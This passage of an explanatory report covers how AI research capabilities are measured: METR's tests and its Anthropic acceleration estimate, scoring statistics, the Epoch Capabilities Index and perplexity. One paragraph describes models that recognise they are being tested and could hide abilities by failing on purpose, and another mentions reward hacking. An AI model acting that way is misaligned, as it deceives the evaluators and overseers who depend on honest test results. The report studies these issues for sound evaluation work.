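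METR's November update includes tasks of this kind. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers score the designs. This takes a good deal of judgment, because an evaluation has to measure something that matters, separate strong models from weak ones, resist cheating and cost little enough to run. In another task, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's.

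Accounts of the results differ in emphasis. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Kinniment and colleagues stress that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, and that on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. These accounts are compatible, because a model's designs can improve steadily for a year without any of them being good enough for METR to use.

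A result of zero also depends on how strictly the designs are judged and how many are tried. If METR's staff had rejected 20 out of 20 designs, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. As with laboratory hypotheses, the figure means little without a human baseline, since professional researchers also discard most of their own ideas.

The philosophy task has a different problem. Philosophers often disagree about whether an argument works, so a model's score must depend on the judges' opinions. A model could lose marks for noticing a flaw that the judges had missed, as in Manheim's example of a cancer that no doctor can see. This is probably a small worry now, but it will grow if models get much better at the task.

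In an interview with MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. Kapoor thinks much more work is needed. Running some of the rejected evaluations anyway would also be useful. If a few proved informative, METR would learn something about its staff's judgment as well as the models'.

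### Judging research by the pace of progress

A tester can ask whether AI speeds up research as a whole, rather than marking each decision it makes. If an AI picked bad experiments or wrote unreliable code, the researchers using it would make slower progress, regardless of its benchmark score. METR tried this at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, mostly for analysing data.

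For its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR divided the rate at which the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen since October 2025 by the rate before then. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the result would be 1.9.

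| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main calculation from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

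The result also depends on scores from internal models, which outsiders cannot run to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a different explanation, in which Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate. Scores from newer internal models make that explanation much less plausible and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

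A ratio of slopes has the same weakness as a time horizon. It assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. If points become easier to gain, the pace will appear to double even though nothing important has changed. The index also mostly reflects tasks with clear answers, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

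#### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said its purpose was to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

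METR's case may therefore be stronger than the published argument, but readers cannot judge by how much. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The removed material also included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing for experiments, so outsiders cannot check the basis for METR's statement that it foresees no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

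The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's announcement about itself. METR chose the questions, disclosed the redactions and published a range wide enough to include a small effect. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the finding.

### What caused the speed-up

The pace of progress can double for reasons other than AI doing research. A company may hire more people, buy more computers or discover a training method that makes the next improvements easy. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

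Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If several causes multiply to double the pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, its factor is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. The calculation is sound but rests on METR's guess. If AI accounted for only half, its factor would be about 1.4.

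Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes between AI increasing the amount of research done and the same amount of research producing more progress. Davidson thinks reinforcement learning had the second effect by opening up fairly easy improvements. Someone who doubts that AI did much of the extra research should therefore conclude that progress accelerated because it became easier.

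Computing power also limits how much research speeds up when researchers work faster. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run. If AI made everything else ten times faster, the whole project would go only 1.8 times faster. Davidson argues that METR's estimate rules out the strongest versions of this concern, because progress roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing. Computing power may still limit progress later.

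Asking researchers how much AI helps them is not enough to establish how much it does. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had too few respondents and coarse questions, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. A company could get better evidence by randomly choosing some comparable projects to do without AI, although few companies would want to slow down their own work to measure this.

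Even a perfect estimate of AI's contribution would not show that AI has good research judgment. People at Anthropic could have chosen all the important directions while AI wrote code and ran experiments faster than they could. In that case, METR's tests of evaluation design would be compatible with its estimate of doubled progress, because they measure different parts of research.

The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated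 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's estimate is about 2, and anything from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising, so its measurement cannot show whether the company is above or below a threshold of 2.

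## Running the test and reading the score

METR at least gave a range with its estimate and disclosed that Anthropic had removed evidence. Most announcements of AI results tell readers less. Tao complains about their unreported failures, hidden costs, undisclosed human help and contamination by published solutions. Epoch AI also criticizes the lack of systematic comparisons between models.

A tester can avoid four of the five faults by setting the test conditions beforehand and publishing them. The exception is contamination, which only the choice of problems can reduce, because a careful procedure doesn't change what was in the model's training data.

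### Counting the failures

Epoch AI calls a set of announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The tester can supply the denominator by fixing the list of problems before the first run and reporting the result for every one. If the problems have to stay secret, the tester can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which would expose any later change. OpenAI's figure of 372 problems is much more informative because the company also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000.

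The number of attempts at each problem matters just as much. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 private FrontierMath problems 32 times. The model solved 29% of them in a single run, but the share solved at least once rose to 35% after two runs, 43% after eight and 46% after all 32. Together, all the models Epoch AI had ever run had solved 57%.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated that about 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time, after allowing for errors in 10%. The later review found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If none of these were among the 57% that models had already solved, only about 10% of the problems were both sound and unsolved. A problem that no model has solved is therefore worth checking for errors before it is counted as hard.

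Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, without success. More attempts might still succeed. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

### Once in many tries, or every time

Whether one success in many attempts is useful depends on the verifier. If a model produces 32 proofs in Lean and one is right, the proof checker easily finds it and the tester has a theorem. If the proofs are in ordinary prose, a referee has to read about 16 of them on average before reaching the right one. First Proof's referees needed 11 hours per solution in October, and at that rate the reading would take roughly 180 hours.

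Someone who relies on a system without checking its work needs it to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

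If a model is right in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* runs drawn at random are all right is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six has 83% accuracy on a single try. Any four of its runs must include a right answer, so it is certain to succeed at least once in four. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the wrong answer, so its chance of being right all four times is 33%.

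The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if they answered all four of its variants correctly in each of four runs. If errors were randomly scattered, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only about 60% of the time, so the models' mistakes were evidently concentrated on particular questions.

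Requiring consistency also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The 86% also has no comparable human score. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them the same question four times. Misreading pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for an agent that inspects plots than for one that proves lemmas. Still, a long project contains many simple steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, so it has to catch its own mistakes.

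### Money, time and settings

GPT-6 Astra had a budget of $300 for each of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős and succeeded on two, which works out to about $10,000 per success. Its cheapest success cost $47. A mathematician with a similar list should expect to pay about $10,000 per result, because nobody knows beforehand which attempt will work.

AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and they change their prices. Testers who report a budget in dollars should therefore publish the number of tokens too. Epoch AI could correct its accounting error in the Astra run only because it had kept the token counts. But the error may also have changed how Astra paced its work, which the correction could not undo. Astra could check its remaining budget during the run, and when it had actually spent $300, the display showed about $140 left. Testers should also publish what they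 tell a model about its limits.

A model's name alone does not identify what researchers tested, because the setting that controls how long the model reasons can change the score. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the strictest consistency test on 35% of the question families at low effort and 68% at the highest.

### Human help and the harness

First Proof gave each system one attempt at each problem, with no further interaction, to rule out human guidance during a run. It also published the systems' code and logs so outsiders can check this.

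People still contribute before the run starts. A harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, contains its designers' ideas about how to approach a problem. Designers who can change the harness after seeing the problems could add hints, so the tester should freeze its code before the designers see them.

It is hard to predict how much a harness will help. In First Proof's October test, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did with a single prompt, while MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer. On the OEIS conjectures, neither a more elaborate harness nor an offline library of papers improved on a basic agent with few tools. But in Leipzig, a code interpreter seems to have added many correct answers. A score measures the combination of model, harness and tools, so the tester should publish all three.

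A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and testers can't simply control whether it does. In an Anthropic audit of four models, Claude Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being evaluated, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This awareness is a greater threat to tests of conduct, such as whether a model admits that it skipped a check, than to tests of proof. A model can't fake a proof that Lean accepts, although it can hide an ability by failing on purpose.

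### What the model has already read

Open problems guard against memorised solutions, but the tester should still publish each model's training cutoff, the date of the newest paper in any library the model could search, and whether it had web access.

Some cases are unclear, which is why Tao writes of the "degree" of contamination. For example, a model may adapt a published argument to a neighbouring problem, as mathematicians do. Comparing repeated attempts can give a clue to how contaminated a result is. Epoch AI's first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of Erdős problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A model reciting a memorised argument would more likely have given the same one each time.

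### How far ten problems can take you

A score from a few problems is an estimate of how the system would do on many similar ones. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. If a system solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For nine successes out of ten, this gives 0.79 ± 0.19, or about 60% to 98%. The simpler formula in many textbooks would give 71% to 109%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. It would also give a range of zero width for a system that solves nothing.

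| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, First Proof, 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra, First Proof, 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| Humanize, First Proof, 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős, 2 of 68 | 3% | 1% to 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Erdős, 0 of 68 | 0% | 0% to 5% |

Measuring a 90% success rate to within five percentage points would take about 140 problems. At 11 hours of refereeing per solution, that is more than 1,500 hours for a single system.

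The formula treats the problems as independent draws from a larger pool, which they rarely are. Some of the Erdős conjectures are closely related, for example, so the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows. The interval also excludes error from faulty answer keys and disagreements between referees.

Running the same ten problems 20 times shows precisely how the system does on those ten, but adds little evidence about how it would do on others. A tester who treats the 200 runs as 200 different problems will get a far narrower confidence interval than the evidence justifies.

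### Comparing systems problem by problem

A tester can still compare ProofCouncil and Astra, even though their intervals overlap so much, because both systems attempted the same problems. The tester can look at the problems that only one of them solved, because problems that both solved or both failed give no information about which is better.

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and Astra solved seven, so the problems that only one of them solved must have split two to zero or three to one in ProofCouncil's favour. If either system had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those problems, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 50% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second. The two extra solutions are therefore no real evidence that ProofCouncil is better.

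On a larger test, the overlap can settle the question. Suppose system A solves 60 of 100 problems and system B solves 50.

| Solved by both | Only by A | Only by B | Chance of so uneven a split between equal systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 2 | 1% |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20% |

The totals are the same in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that A is better.

Results for each problem can also show where an advantage comes from. In Epoch AI's 2025 collection, ChatGPT Agent solved 49% of the FrontierMath problems at least once in 16 runs, and GPT-5 solved 46% in 32 runs. Despite these similar totals, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system did, while GPT-5 solved one, probably because ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search.

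The systems should also run under the same conditions. In First Proof's October test, Astra ran at its maximum reasoning effort and scored seven, while Anthropic's Siege used Claude Opus 5.5 below its maximum effort and scored three. These scores compare the two entries, but they do not show how the underlying models would compare at equal settings.

### A general scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

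Research tests now saturate within months, so it is tempting to replace them with a general measure of ability. The obvious candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which METR used in its study of Anthropic. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In a simple version,

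expected score = σ(a(C − D)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the same function that critique-resilient benchmarking uses to turn a number into a probability.

Models can be compared on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same benchmarks. If a few models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results link the two, so a model that has taken only the new test can be placed on the same scale. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that the index does not saturate the way many single benchmarks do.

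This is true only while somebody keeps adding harder tests. Under the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark requires as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%. If every benchmark were nearly saturated, one or two mistakes in an answer key could change a model's index score as much as a real advance would. So the index depends on new research tests and can't replace them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is useful for tracking trends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Small differences between models are less reliable because each score is uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, for example, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A newer statistical method, described in Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives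 better-founded intervals and allows direct comparisons between two models.

On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. Kelly and colleagues, who prioritized consistency, ranked Astra first and Fable 5.2 ninth. A single score can't capture both results, and neither ranking shows which model would find a better proof.

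### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and requires no test questions. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI.

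A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The log-perplexity is also called the pretraining loss when developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

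The measure needs no answer key or referees, and developers can calculate it before a model has learned to act as an agent. It also leaves room for improvement long after models have reached the top scores on most benchmarks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, calls it an excellent research tool and reports the company's own figures. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and it is 0.225 for the company's best internal model.

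Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table shows OpenAI's loss figures beside Anthropic's index scores for the same models, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

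GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. By January 2026, however, GPT-5.2 Pro was solving open Erdős problems, a change that a tester tracking only perplexity would have missed.

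Since early 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to calculations in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The capabilities index has not sped up nearly as much, so there is no stable rate for converting one measure into the other.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity does not capture. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose with newer releases at about half the rate of the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Nobody knows whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

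Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would be easy to game. Companies would want their loss to look worse, since customers don't pay for a low one, and they could raise it by changing the end of pretraining without weakening the finished product. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores.

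Comparing companies' scores is difficult even without gaming. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its log-perplexity is 0.69, though it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this problem. But OpenAI's current figures are also not comparable with Anthropic's because OpenAI measured its models on a small set of its own code.

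A model can also predict better without getting more answers right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate. On questions with two possible answers, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 51% gets every question right and has a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth gets one in ten wrong, but has a lower perplexity of 1.11.

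Perplexity may be most useful as an early warning. Pachocki, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, expects new transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, and at the recent rate the company would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months. But Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to prepare harder research tests, but only running those tests can show whether a model can do the research. Kaplan similarly wants to keep loss as a signal, alongside the capabilities index and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

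### Matching the claim to the evidence

Each claim in the table assumes that the tester has published the conditions of the test.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| One announced solution | This combination of model, people and computing produced the result at least once |
| Correct short answers to withheld questions | The system finds the answers to this share of such questions; its reasoning may still be wrong |
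| Proofs of unpublished results that referees accept | The system can prove results of the kind that the contributors had already proved, at a rate within the interval |
| A Lean proof of a trusted formal statement | The theorem is true |
| A score on a fixed list of open problems | The system settles this share of the list on this budget, and those results are new if a literature search finds no earlier proof |
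| An answer that survived criticism | The named critics raised no objection that the judges upheld |
| Successful laboratory trials, with a human baseline | The system's proposals do better or worse than scientists' proposals in this experiment |
| A time horizon | The system completes about half of well-specified tasks that take a skilled person this long |
| Faster progress at a company | Research there has sped up, and AI is a plausible cause |
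| A higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | The model does better across many benchmarks, mostly with clear answers |
| Lower perplexity on the same text, with the same tokens | The model predicts that text better |
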